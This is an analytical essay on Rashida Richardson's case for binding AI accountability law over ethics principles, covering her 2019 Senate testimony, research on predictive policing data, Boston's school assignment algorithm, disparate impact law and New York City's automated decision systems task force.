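# Rashida Richardson on enforceable AI accountability versus ethics principles

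## The 2019 Senate testimony and the case against self-regulation

Rashida Richardson is an American civil rights lawyer and technology policy scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Richardson holds that binding law should govern AI systems that affect people's rights and opportunities, and that the public needs accountability, meaning that an outside body can demand information, judge conduct and impose consequences. Technology companies and many governments have preferred lighter measures, such as ethics principles and self-regulation. Ethics principles are published statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that carry no legal penalty if broken. Under self-regulation, companies set, check and enforce the rules for their own products.

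Richardson graduated from Northeastern University's law school in 2011 and spent three months that autumn at Facebook, reviewing government requests for user data. After some years in HIV law, Richardson joined the New York Civil Liberties Union in January 2015 as legislative counsel, drafting bills and lobbying on surveillance, privacy, schools and housing. Richardson was director of policy research at the AI Now Institute from April 2018 to October 2020 and testified to the Senate in that role. In July 2021, Richardson joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on data and democracy, then served from February 2022 to April 2023 as attorney advisor to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Richardson then became senior counsel for AI at Mastercard, which is subject to FTC rules, and the job included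 writing internal AI governance policies. Richardson left Mastercard in December 2025 and has been senior advisor for technology and innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office since March 2026.

### AI Now and the ethics principles of 2018 and 2019

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now, which launched as an institute at New York University in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Many sets of AI ethics principles appeared during its first two years. Microsoft, Facebook and Axon, which makes stun guns and police body cameras, set up advisory boards on AI ethics, according to a press article on the AI Now Institute's site, *The Google AI Ethics Board With Actual Power Is Still Around*. The European Union released guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted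 AI principles a month later.

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), a group of ten that included Richardson, wrote in *AI Now Report 2018* that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how engineers build software unless a company ties them to accountability and daily working practice. They added that ethics codes are "rarely backed by enforcement, oversight, or consequences for deviation". They also suspected that a code can blunt criticism by letting a company admit a problem without giving up any power over how it builds its products.

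There was some evidence for the first of these claims, but it was thin. In the AI Now Institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability*, a speaker at the institute's 2018 symposium cited a study in which software engineers did not commonly change their behaviour after exposure to an ethics code. But reading a code is a weak intervention, so we can infer little from the study about a company that gives a review board the power to stop a product. Whittaker and colleagues objected to relying on codes alone. In addition to government regulation, they wanted companies to put rank-and-file employees on boards of directors, appoint external ethics boards, and let outside experts audit key systems and publish what they found.

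### Three risks

On 25 June 2019 a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on persuasive technology, meaning design that changes what people think or do, such as a feed built to keep them scrolling. The subcommittee's chairman, John Thune, was preparing a bill to let people use a platform without algorithms using their personal data to shape what they see. Richardson testified beside Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Maggie Stanphill, a user experience director at Google, and Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research.

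The written statement covered much more than social media. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, Richardson (2019) named three risks that current law and business incentives fail to address: biased data and systems, optimization for the company's interests, and "black boxes" that the public cannot see into.

The testimony's main example of bias is a hiring tool that Amazon built as an experiment. The tool learned from past hiring decisions, which had favoured men, so it marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's" or who had attended either of two women's colleges. Amazon abandoned it in 2018. Richardson stressed that one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world had failed to repair the tool, while start-ups went on selling similar services. However, the episode also lends some support to self-regulation, since Amazon dropped the tool without an order from any regulator.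 It better supports Richardson's later point that if Amazon had sold the tool to other employers instead, no law would have helped them discover the fault.

Richardson also doubted that companies could remove such bias through technical fixes, which change data, models or outputs to reduce measured disparities between groups. Drawing on a study of police records written with two co-authors, Richardson thought such fixes would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, once biased outcomes feed back into new data. Discrimination law offered limited help because it mostly addresses individual acts.

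Optimization causes a different kind of harm. Waze, Google's navigation app, sent highway commuters down residential streets to give them a quicker route. The streets could not handle the traffic, and accidents there rose. The app also directed some drivers towards forest fires during an evacuation. The residents of those streets were not Waze's customers, so the company had little commercial reason to consider the harm to them.

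An exchange at the hearing illustrated this argument, because a firm that regulates itself also chooses how to define terms such as "persuasive." Stanphill told senators that Google, including YouTube, does not use persuasive technology. Senator Brian Schatz could not make sense of the answer and asked Richardson for help. In *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), the U.S. Senate's printed record of the hearing, Richardson replies that a company has a business incentive to define "persuasive" narrowly.

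These systems are black boxes for both technical and legal reasons. Companies run them on their own servers, where outsiders have no regular right of inspection, and invoke trade secrecy when someone asks to look. Richardson wrote that there is often no evidence that a legitimate inspection would put a company at any competitive disadvantage.

The central argument against self-regulation is that outsiders cannot check whether a product is safe or useful without information that only the company holds. Self-regulation and technical fixes both leave technology companies in control of that information. The companies, in Richardson's phrase, "remain the gatekeepers", and the public has to take their word about their products.

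The testimony cites cases in which information became public outside the companies' normal channels. Reporters obtained internal documents showing that IBM's Watson system had recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Google employees publicly protested Dragonfly, the company's secret project for a search engine in China. Outside researchers and lawsuits exposed the skew in Facebook's housing and job advertisements. These cases don't establish how often such failures occur, so they can't show whether technology firms police themselves worse than other industries do.

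The statement's general claim that history shows the limits of self-regulation and technical fixes is less well supported. Richardson cited three works for it. One, a news investigation of food poisoning linked to plants that company-paid inspectors had passed as safe, is directly relevant. Another is a paper on the limits of fairness research in computer science. The third, *Self-Regulation Failure*, a 1996 review by the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Todd Heatherton, is about people who cannot control their impulses, not industry.

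### The seven recommendations

The statement ends with seven proposals under the heading "AI Now's Policy Recommendations for Congress". They are the institute's, although Richardson presented them aloud in the first person and senators referred to them as Richardson's. Earlier versions of four of them appear in the 2018 report, with different wording. AI Now had written then that AI companies "should waive" trade secrecy, but by 2019 it wanted Congress to require them to.

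| Recommendation | What it would require | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy waivers | Companies give up trade secret and similar claims that hinder oversight; vendors do so before they sign a public contract | The public body that buys the system, through the contract; state and federal consumer protection agencies would also gain easier access |
| Disclosure by name and vendor | Companies tell the public which technologies play a part in decisions about consumers, and who supplied them | No agency named; consumers would use the notice to assert their due process rights |
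| Truth in advertising | Vendors answer for claims such as "objective" prediction under existing law on deceptive advertising | The FTC |
| A revived Office of Technology Assessment | Experts review risky technologies before release and monitor them afterwards | The Office, which would work for Congress |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report unethical or unlawful uses of AI receive stronger legal protection | No agency named |
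| Supply-chain reporting | Companies account for training data, test data, models and other components, and for energy use and labour | The executive agency that regulates AI in the sector concerned |
| Algorithmic impact assessments | Companies review a product's likely effects and publish the review before the public uses it | No agency named; public scrutiny does much of the work |

Disclosure by name and vendor would tell a person turned down by a bank or employer that the judgement came from, say, a Google or Amazon product. The person otherwise has no way to learn this, because large technology companies license their models to other firms, often under nondisclosure agreements. The advertising proposal needed the least new law because the FTC already had the authority. According to Richardson, the agency had not yet examined many of these systems.

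The proposal for an Office of Technology Assessment fits poorly with AI Now's earlier work. The original office analysed scientific questions for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Richardson wanted a new one to judge whether a technology warranted restrictions before release, but did not say who would impose them. Six months earlier, Whittaker and colleagues had warned that a national AI safety body would struggle to match the expertise of agencies in health, education or criminal justice. Richardson's answer was that the office could consult practitioners and people the technology was likely to affect. Consulting them would improve the office's advice but would not give it power over a product.

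Full accountability requires consequences as well as disclosure, and the seven proposals are weak on consequences. Most would make companies disclose information. Only the advertising proposal points to an agency that already has the power to punish, and none creates a new right to sue.

When Thune asked whether transparency was the right policy response, Richardson called it "an interim step". She said lawmakers need transparency to understand a system, but they also need liability for bad or negligent actors, because companies otherwise have little reason to look for problems before releasing a product. Schatz then asked about human supervision of algorithms. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Richardson replied that liability should extend to the people who decide a system's goals, design and use, and that a front-line employee who had no say in the design should not bear it alone.

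Richardson's written answers after the hearing are more technical and show how much data a regulator would need. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked what data would be needed to examine Facebook and Google for civil rights violations. Richardson used Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and Facebook's job advertisements as her example. An investigator would want the forms on which advertisers choose their audience, the choices they made, the demographics of the people they selected and of the people who saw the advertisement, results for similar advertisements, and data on how users behaved. Both sets of demographics matter because advertisers choose the target audience but Facebook alone controls delivery, and research had found skew in delivery as well. Title VII allows statistical proof of disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can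 be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, but Facebook holds the statistics. Richardson added that the case law was also unsettled, for instance on how to treat an employer that learns of a discriminatory outcome and then changes how it uses the platform.

### Replies from Google, Wolfram and later scholars

Blumenthal also asked the other witnesses to respond to the seven proposals in writing. Google's answer addressed transparency but not whistleblowers, advertising law or the Office of Technology Assessment. Google wrote that publishing the full code behind its products would help spammers and other bad actors manipulate them, could expose private data, and would tell ordinary users less than a good explanation of a result. This is a sound objection to publishing code, but a weaker one to letting an agency inspect it confidentially, which is what the argument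 about trade secrecy mainly concerned. Google also listed general liability frameworks among the areas where government could help.

Wolfram's objections were shorter and mostly about drafting. Wolfram called the trade secrecy proposal "overly broad" if it meant removing all such protection for technology, but AI Now's text covers only claims that hinder oversight. Wolfram had a stronger objection in asking what counts as a technology "involved" in a decision. A database or an operating system is involved in nearly everything, so a statute without a threshold would make useful disclosures hard to find among trivial ones. The supply-chain proposal has the same defect, because AI Now did not say whether the account should cover only software or also hardware and networks.

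Wolfram raised computational irreducibility in discussing impact assessments: for many computations, the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. This limits what anyone can foresee before release, but AI Now's framework for government called for continued monitoring after a system goes into use, which is a sensible response to that limit.

In 2025, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, who share Richardson's distrust of self-regulation, offered a more searching criticism in the law essay *Against AI Half Measures*. They call AI ethics "a poor substitute for laws", much as AI Now had. But they also consider transparency a half measure, along with bias mitigation and individual control over data, and they make the same criticism of audits, assessments and certifications. They argue that companies have repeatedly reduced such procedures in privacy law to box-checking, without changing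 their business models. They want legislators to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies, ban the most dangerous designs and give injured people a right to sue.

By that standard, at least three of the seven recommendations (disclosure, supply-chain reporting and impact assessments) are half measures. I do not think Richardson would have disputed all of this criticism in 2019, since she told Thune that transparency was not an end in itself. Hartzog and colleagues also accept that these tools are a necessary start and object chiefly to relying on them alone. But the criticism does apply to the document Congress received, which does not recommend the stronger measures of liability and prohibition.

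### What can be said for principles

Advocates of principles and other "soft law" have a serious case, partly supported by the same hearing record. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote to the subcommittee that it had helped draft the OECD's AI principles and that 42 countries, including the United States, had endorsed them. No binding law on AI covered nearly as many countries in 2019. Principles are also quicker to adopt and easier to revise than legislation, which often fails to pass. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a House bill that Richardson cited as a sign of growing interest in impact assessments, never became law.

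Principles can also lay the groundwork for laws. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding and carries fines, defines an AI system much as the OECD does. When countries base their laws on a common definition, companies can comply more easily and regulators can cooperate more easily.

This is a good argument for using principles as a first draft of law, but a poor one for using them in place of law. The OECD contributed a definition, which settles only which systems a law covers. The EU's legislators added the duties and fines five years after the principles. In the meantime, signing the OECD text gave no regulator access to Facebook's delivery data. The argument is even weaker for company codes, since no legislature backs them and companies can rewrite them when they like.

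Whether soft law hastens or delays legislation is harder to settle. The experts in the article about AI Now's criticisms wondered whether companies published principles mainly to head off regulation, but that is a suspicion about motive. Senator Todd Young asked the witnesses whether Congress should set requirements or guidelines for best practice. He worried that transparency rules could amount to a ban on innovation as AI grew more complex, and offered the EU's voluntary guidelines as a possible model. None of the witnesses was familiar with those guidelines. Richardson proposed impact assessments and insisted that companies publish them, so that people could debate whether a tool brought a net benefit or was too risky to be available.

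Richardson was more patient with principles that came from government. When the White House issued guidelines on AI in 2020, Richardson told the news site Recode, "It will take time to assess how effective these principles are in practice", and added that setting boundaries for federal agencies and private companies would give people who work on accountability a clearer view. In May 2020, Richardson and Amba Kak, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, published the essay "Artificial Intelligence Policies Must Focus on Impact and Accountability" with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

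## Police records, school assignment and the limits of technical fairness fixes

Richardson's doubts about technical fairness fixes come mainly from research on police records. Amazon's engineers could make their hiring tool ignore the word "women's", but they could not rule out that it would use another stand-in for sex. Police data are even harder to correct, because the department that uses the predictions also produces the records anyone would use to test them.

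### Thirteen police departments

Predictive policing software analyses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined what happens when those data come from police who were breaking the law. They use the term "dirty data" to cover records of planted evidence, false reports, racially biased arrests and crime figures that commanders manipulated.

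The researchers looked for places where the use or development of predictive software overlapped with police misconduct documented in a source such as a government-commissioned investigation or a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement. Thirteen jurisdictions qualified. The researchers then read court filings, contracts, marketing material and press reports to learn whether data from the periods of misconduct could have reached the software. The data were available to the software in nine jurisdictions, and the evidence was unclear in the other four.

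"Available" is an easy standard to meet, and the nine include Suffolk County, New York, even though the researchers could not identify the vendor of its system. They picked only departments already in trouble, so we can't use the nine out of thirteen to estimate how common the problem is nationally.

Chicago provides the best evidence. The city's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender, and most of its variables came from arrest records. The Justice Department found that Chicago officers used unconstitutional force during the same years and sometimes described it falsely in their reports. When the list became public in 2017, after a lawsuit over access to records, it held 398,684 people, including about 56% of the city's Black men under thirty. More than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been the victim of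 a crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied an early version and found no reduction in gun violence. But people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have an officer record a street contact with them.

In New Orleans the link is less direct. The data-mining company Palantir supplied the city with free software from 2012 to 2018, under a contract that key officials did not know about. The system used police reports, calls for service and the cards officers fill in after street encounters. Federal investigators had already found unlawful stops and arrests there between 2005 and 2011. According to city documents, the victims and perpetrators the system identified were overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Richardson and colleagues took their resemblance to the people police had targeted as a sign of dirty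 data, but conceded there could be other explanations. An obvious one is that shootings in the city fell most heavily on young Black men.

The evidence from Maricopa County, Arizona, is weaker still. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, but the researchers found no sign that the office ran its own predictive system. Four cities in the county had used or tried one, and at least two of them shared a regional database with the sheriff. The article's introduction counts Maricopa among the nine jurisdictions, but its appendix lists the county as "unclear", which fits the evidence better.

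Documents of this kind can establish that tainted records went into a system, as they do for Chicago, but not how much those records changed the predictions. To find that out, a researcher would have to run the software with and without the suspect data, or compare its forecasts with a measure of crime that the police did not produce. Vendors and departments had disclosed too little for either test.

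### Why a model cannot repair the record

The argument against a technical fix depends more on missing data than on the thirteen departments. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year. Police patrol the first heavily and record 40 of them, but record only 10 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the first neighbourhood four times as risky. Police would then send more patrols there and record more offences the next year. A statistician could correct the original figures by multiplying the first by 2.5 and the second by 10, but only if they knew how many offences the police had missed. Richardson and her colleagues concluded that "there is no technical 'fix'" for data nobody recorded.

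They also had two practical reasons. Police departments have little incentive to identify their own bad records for a vendor to remove. No method exists for spotting unlawful practices as they happen, so live data can bring in new bias.

Vendors responded to concerns about biased police records by choosing their data selectively. PredPol, which sold software that forecasts the location of crimes, left out drug offences and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. For minor offences, its competitor HunchLab preferred to use the public's calls for service. Richardson and colleagues replied that callers have prejudices too, and that officers decide whether to record an incident as a crime. But the National Academies of Sciences, whose report they cite, considered it an open question whether calls for service are racially biased.

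I think the objection is strong for drug offences and weaker for burglary or assault, where researchers can survey people about crimes they never reported. Richardson and colleagues use a federal estimate that less than half of violent crimes are reported to the police. But such surveys rarely have enough respondents to correct the police figures for a single neighbourhood, and place-based software forecasts crime at that scale or smaller.

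Richardson and colleagues' most useful proposal in the article is that future reform agreements should restrict the use of data from the years when a police department acted unlawfully. Courts and investigators had ordered many departments to reform, but none of the agreements included such a restriction. A judge could enforce one without deciding how biased each record was.

### Boston's school lists

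Boston's school assignment system is easier to examine because outside evaluators had the enrolment data. Until 2014 the city had three zones, and a child could attend any school in the home zone or within a mile of home. The district then adopted an algorithm that makes a separate list of schools for each child. It was meant to give families good schools closer to home. In *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan*, O'Brien and Hill (2020) explain the steps using the example of a kindergarten child in the Roxbury neighbourhood. The district ranks schools in tiers by test results and academic growth, with Tier 1 the best.

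1. The algorithm finds the two closest Tier 1 schools, the four closest in Tiers 1 and 2, and the six closest in Tiers 1 to 3. These groups overlap, and the child gets at least six schools.
2. It adds any other school within a mile of home.
3. It adds schools with suitable programmes or extra capacity, citywide schools and schools that siblings attend.
4. The family ranks the schools on the list, and a lottery helps decide who gets each place.

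Every child therefore has the same guaranteed minimum, and the rules do not mention race. The system did shorten journeys. Under the old plan, a quarter of kindergarten children travelled more than 1.95 miles, compared with 1.45 miles under the new one.

Whether access was fair depends on how it is measured. For kindergarten, racial groups had similar numbers of Tier 1 and Tier 2 seats on their lists. But a child has less chance of getting a seat when more children want it, so the evaluators also calculated "seat shares". They divided the seats at each school by the number of other students with that school on their lists, then added up the results for each child. If two children each have one good school with 100 seats on their lists, and 200 others can apply to the first child's school and 600 to the second's, the first child has a share of 0.5 and the second about 0.17. By this measure,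 children in Boston's southern neighbourhoods of Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan had a third of the practical access to top-tier schools that children in the best-served areas had.

The choice of measure also matters for results. O'Brien and Hill's figures for kindergarten show a much smaller gap in first choices than in school quality:

| Group | Attending a Tier 1 school | Attending a Tier 4 school | Received first choice |
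|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.1% | 9.5% | 81.6% |
| Black | 11.5% | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| Latino | 18.0% | 24.3% | 74.2% |
| White | 44.3% | 9.7% | 80.9% |

An auditor who checked only how often children got their first choice would find white children 11 percentage points ahead of Black children, but the gap in attendance at Tier 1 schools is 33 points. Families can rank only the schools on their lists, and they may avoid schools where they don't expect to get a seat.

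A better metric would have detected much of this, and the evaluators recommended rewriting the algorithm to account for competition. They also found a clear error in the sixth-grade lists, one that engineers can fix. The district had built the lists from schools with kindergartens and then deleted those without a sixth grade, so more than half the sixth-graders in Roslindale and Jamaica Plain had no Tier 1 school.

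Technical fairness fixes can't create good schools in neighborhoods that lack them. No sixth-grader in Mattapan had a Tier 1 school within 1.5 miles. An algorithm can give such a child a better chance at a distant school, but the child would have to travel farther and would take another child's place. A fairness metric applied to assignments treats the supply of schools as fixed, so it doesn't measure this part of the failure.

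A metric for access would also leave out the effect on integration. O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, found that schools had begun to draw on a pool of children less mixed by race and geography. They called the changes "not alarming in their magnitude", though potentially troubling, and found that the inequalities in access existed before the system.

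### Segregation as the root cause

In *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society*, Richardson (2021) uses Boston to argue that developers go wrong when they decide what problem to solve, before they write any code. In her view, the designers had a "myopic understanding" of segregation. They knew that race and income correlated with geography but did not ask what history had caused this, or how that history had also determined where good schools were. So they failed to see that their approach was futile.

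There is little evidence that the city was unaware of the plan's limits. *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston* compared possible plans and included diversity among its measures. According to CommonWealth Magazine's *Report on Boston school assignment plan is troubling*, supporters and opponents of the reform both said in 2012 and 2013 that assignment could not cure unequal school quality. It seems more likely that the city understood this and went ahead anyway, since changing an algorithm is cheaper than improving schools. That would make the failure political, which arguably supports Richardson's wider case against treating such problems as technical.

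The essay applies the same reasoning to policing. Segregation concentrated poverty in certain neighbourhoods, police treated those neighbourhoods as disorderly and patrolled them more, and software trained on the resulting records now sends police back there. A developer who corrects the arrest data does not change the segregation or the patrols that shaped it. Crime maps also focus on street crime and leave out fraud and corporate offences, which are hard to tie to a location.

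Richardson is less careful about Chicago's $18 million policing pilot of 2017. Officials credited its technology with a 39% fall in shootings in one district. Richardson suggests that violence may have moved elsewhere and admits this is "merely conjecture", but still calls the official conclusion erroneous. The conjecture shows only that the conclusion was unproven. Richardson's preferred comparison is an estimate that less segregation could cut the city's homicide rate by 30%, but this rests on a statistical association and has similar weaknesses.

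As a remedy, she proposes transformative justice, which seeks to change the social conditions behind a harm and gives the people affected a part in deciding what to do. In Boston this would presumably mean first asking parents in Mattapan about schools, then turning to software. But the essay leaves the details to later work and names no body that could compel anyone to act. It also criticizes legal proposals for transparency and oversight as mostly procedural, which also describes several of the recommendations Richardson had presented to the Senate two years earlier.

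### What a lawsuit adds

Civil rights law is narrower than transformative justice, but it is enforceable. Injured people can sue and use discovery to demand documents and data from the other side, and a judge can order changes. Court hearings in New Orleans also gave outsiders a rare look at the Palantir system, after Kentrell Hickerson, a convicted man, argued that prosecutors should have disclosed its analysis of him. Court orders have limits, though, and in 2016 a judge held Maricopa officers in contempt for defying the 2013 order.

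Richardson cautioned senators in 2019 that discrimination law deals mostly with individual acts and is poorly suited to systemic or computational bias. Disparate impact law is the main exception. In an employment case, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. If the employer defends the practice as a business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Technical fairness work can supply that alternative, so it is often more useful to civil rights lawyers than Richardson's criticism suggests.

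Facebook tried a technical fix for discrimination in its housing advertisements. After civil rights groups sued, the company agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. It also removed such traits from the tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, observes that technology developers increasingly decide which features are closely enough linked to race, a question once left to courts and juries. The Justice Department disagreed with Facebook's decisions, alleging in June 2022 that the revised tool still discriminated and that Facebook's delivery system skewed who saw an advertisement even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience.

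Under the settlement, Meta, Facebook's parent company, dropped the tool and built a "variance reduction system". The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those of everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts Meta's bids in the advertising auction to narrow the difference. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 42% of views, the variance is 8%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and the variance by estimated race to the same level for 81.0%. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, reported that Meta met its targets.

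Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by buying advertisements. It reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They also noted that the settlement counts views rather than individuals, and that a company could comply by showing housing advertisements to fewer people in every group.

Even so, this is a success for technical work, and Richardson's argument has to allow for it. Meta could do it because it knows who saw each advertisement, whereas a police department does not know about the crimes it missed. The success also required a federal lawsuit, numerical targets and an outside reviewer.

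### The law in late 2026

The federal government has since turned against the legal theory that made such cases easier. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved that September to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money, including many police departments. That repeal matters especially for predictive policing because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue under those rules, which left only the government to enforce them.

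Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. The leading AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over forty, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, after more than a hundred rejections. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be directly liable. In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged forty and over join a collective claim of age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the case has exposed a vendor to more litigation than Richardson's 2019 recommendations would have.

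States have taken different approaches to AI discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. Under a Texas law that took effect the same month, disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but later postponed its start. Trump criticized the Colorado law in a December 2025 order that also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

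The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would ban algorithms that have an unjustified disparate impact in areas such as housing, employment and credit. It would also require independent audits before and after release and let individuals sue. Democrats reintroduced it in Congress in December 2025, and it has not become law.

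## New York City's task force and the rules Richardson drew from it

People can't challenge an automated decision in court if they don't know that software was involved. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to help New Yorkers find out. The bill covered automated decision systems (ADS), software that aids or replaces a human decision affecting people's rights, opportunities or safety. Agencies that used such systems to target services, impose penalties or direct policing would have had to publish the source code and let the public test it. Constituents had asked Vacca how the systems reached their results, and he couldn't answer.

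*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) recounts how the council narrowed the bill. At a hearing that October, where Richardson testified for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), city officials objected that publishing the code might not be feasible, would make city computers less secure and would help people game the systems. A later draft instead required a list of every system, plus either a plan for releasing technical information or a statement of what prevented its release. By December the council had removed that requirement too, leaving only a task force to advise the mayor and council. The bill passed 47–0 and became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

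The law called for recommendations on six subjects, including how a person could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately harmed a protected group. It did not require agencies to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information. Richardson's employer, the NYCLU, accepted the compromise and supported the bill in a press release on the day of the vote, *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency*.

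### The task force and its report

De Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018, and its members spent much of the following autumn and winter debating what an ADS was. On 4 April 2019 the chairs told the council that the task force still had no agreed definition and had not reviewed any city systems, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to see some. The city also did not plan to produce a list of its systems. AI Now responded by publishing a chart of systems that New York agencies were known to use, which it compiled from press reports and public documents.

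By the time it reported in November, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had reviewed four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. It recommended a central office to write guidelines, help agencies decide which systems deserved most attention, and develop a way to assess those systems for disproportionate impact. It also recommended that agencies publish information about the most important systems where the law allowed. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer the day the task force reported.

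The report also contains the city's defence. Local Law 49 defined an ADS so broadly that the term could cover a clerk adding up a spreadsheet column. Some members worried that examining real systems might breach privacy, security or proprietary restrictions. Members also disagreed about whether the new office should have enforcement powers and what it could lawfully do, so they recommended only the functions they all agreed on.

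The complaint about the definition has some merit, but it doesn't explain the delay. The task force eventually proposed to rank systems by features such as their use of personal data and how much harm they could cause. It could have applied the same test in 2018 to a few systems, and AI Now's chart shows that candidates were easy to find. The reliance on consensus probably did more damage. The police and education departments had seats on the task force, so agencies under review could in effect veto recommendations they disliked.

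### The shadow report

*Confronting Black Boxes* is a shadow report, which is a review of a government's work by outside groups. Richardson edited it, and 26 other people from civil rights groups, universities and AI Now contributed, so its recommendations come from a coalition. They wrote it before the official report came out and did not assess that report's proposals.

The coalition wanted a public list of every agency's systems, with no exceptions. Each entry would explain what the system was for, whom it affected and how to challenge it. It would also include technical records, such as tests for bias. An agency that withheld details would have to justify doing so in writing to the council and the city comptroller. Anyone who asked for an explanation of a decision would get one within 20 days, or within five business days for critical matters such as public benefits. Agencies would also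 consult experts and affected residents several times while developing a system, preferably starting before the design stage.

The rules on agency use were stricter than anything in the official report. If a system harmed a protected group, the agency would have to stop using it at once if staff had a comparable way to do the work without it. If they didn't, it would have to announce a redesign and involve the affected community within 90 days. The coalition also asked the council to let injured people sue, a step missing from the Senate proposals.

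One of the coalition's tests needs redrafting. US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants, for example, a rate below 40% for Black applicants is a warning sign. Richardson's shadow report instead refers to rates that vary "by four-fifths or more". Read literally, that wording would give no warning until the rate for Black applicants fell to 10%.

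### Two definitions of an ADS

The task force's trouble with definitions led to a law review article, *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022). It offers two definitions, which Richardson developed in workshops with nine scholars and practitioners. Governments need a broad definition to find out what systems their agencies use and a narrower one to ban or restrict systems.

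The broad definition is meant for task forces, studies and inventories. It covers any tool, formula or process that uses computation to automate, analyse, aid, augment or replace government decisions, judgements or policy implementation. It lists 25 functions, such as predicting and calculating, and nine things a system might affect, including behaviour and residence.

The narrow definition is for bans and for heavier obligations such as audits. It covers systems, software or processes that use computation to aid or replace the same government activities, and that affect opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. It lists only five functions: predicting, classifying, optimizing, identifying and recommending. Neither definition mentions techniques such as neural networks, because techniques change and many of the officials and judges who apply a law would not understand the terms.

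| Element of the narrow definition | Teacher evaluation model | Gang database | Email spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses computation | Statistical analysis of pupils' test scores | Database software, sometimes with a points total | Calculates the probability that a message is spam |
| Aids or replaces a government decision, judgement or policy | Yes: tenure, pay and dismissal | Yes: decisions by police and other officials | No |
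| Affects opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety | Yes: teachers' jobs and due process rights | Yes: jobs, housing, immigration and exposure to police force | Only if it malfunctions |
| Functions | Predicts pupils' progress and classifies teachers | Classifies and identifies people | Classifies messages |
| Covered? | Yes | Yes | No |

Teacher evaluation is the simplest case. Suppose a value-added model, the most common type, predicts that a class will gain ten points on a state test, but the class gains only six. The model attributes the shortfall to the teacher, and typically rates a teacher "ineffective" if the result is more than one standard deviation below zero. Richardson cites research in which teachers rated effective one year had a 25% to 59% chance of being rated ineffective the next, or the reverse.

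Gang databases are a better test of the definition because they look like passive records. But under a former police policy in Providence, Rhode Island, officers used 14 weighted criteria and had to add anyone who scored ten points or more. Admitting to gang membership was worth ten by itself. The calculation is simple, but the label can affect a person's job applications and immigration proceedings.

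The definition excludes the spam filter because nobody designs or uses one to help make government decisions, even though the filter's mathematics is more advanced than Providence's and a fault could block an important message. Richardson would not automatically exempt accounting software, because some of it also informs layoffs and cuts to services.

These cases greatly weaken the objection that such definitions cover too much. Including a harmless tool in an inventory only adds a line to a list, so doing that by mistake matters much less than banning the tool by mistake. Exempting all spreadsheets would also be dangerous. Idaho used a formula in an Excel file to cut Medicaid benefits by 20% to 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional.

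The narrow definition still leaves hard cases, such as a caseworker's internet search, which can "aid" a decision that affects someone's access to benefits. Richardson relies on exemptions to exclude such tools and wants officials to judge each exemption in its local context, which leaves much of the difficult work to the agencies. The five functions don't narrow the scope much either, because under the definition systems "can involve" them but don't have to.

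### Algorithmic impact assessments

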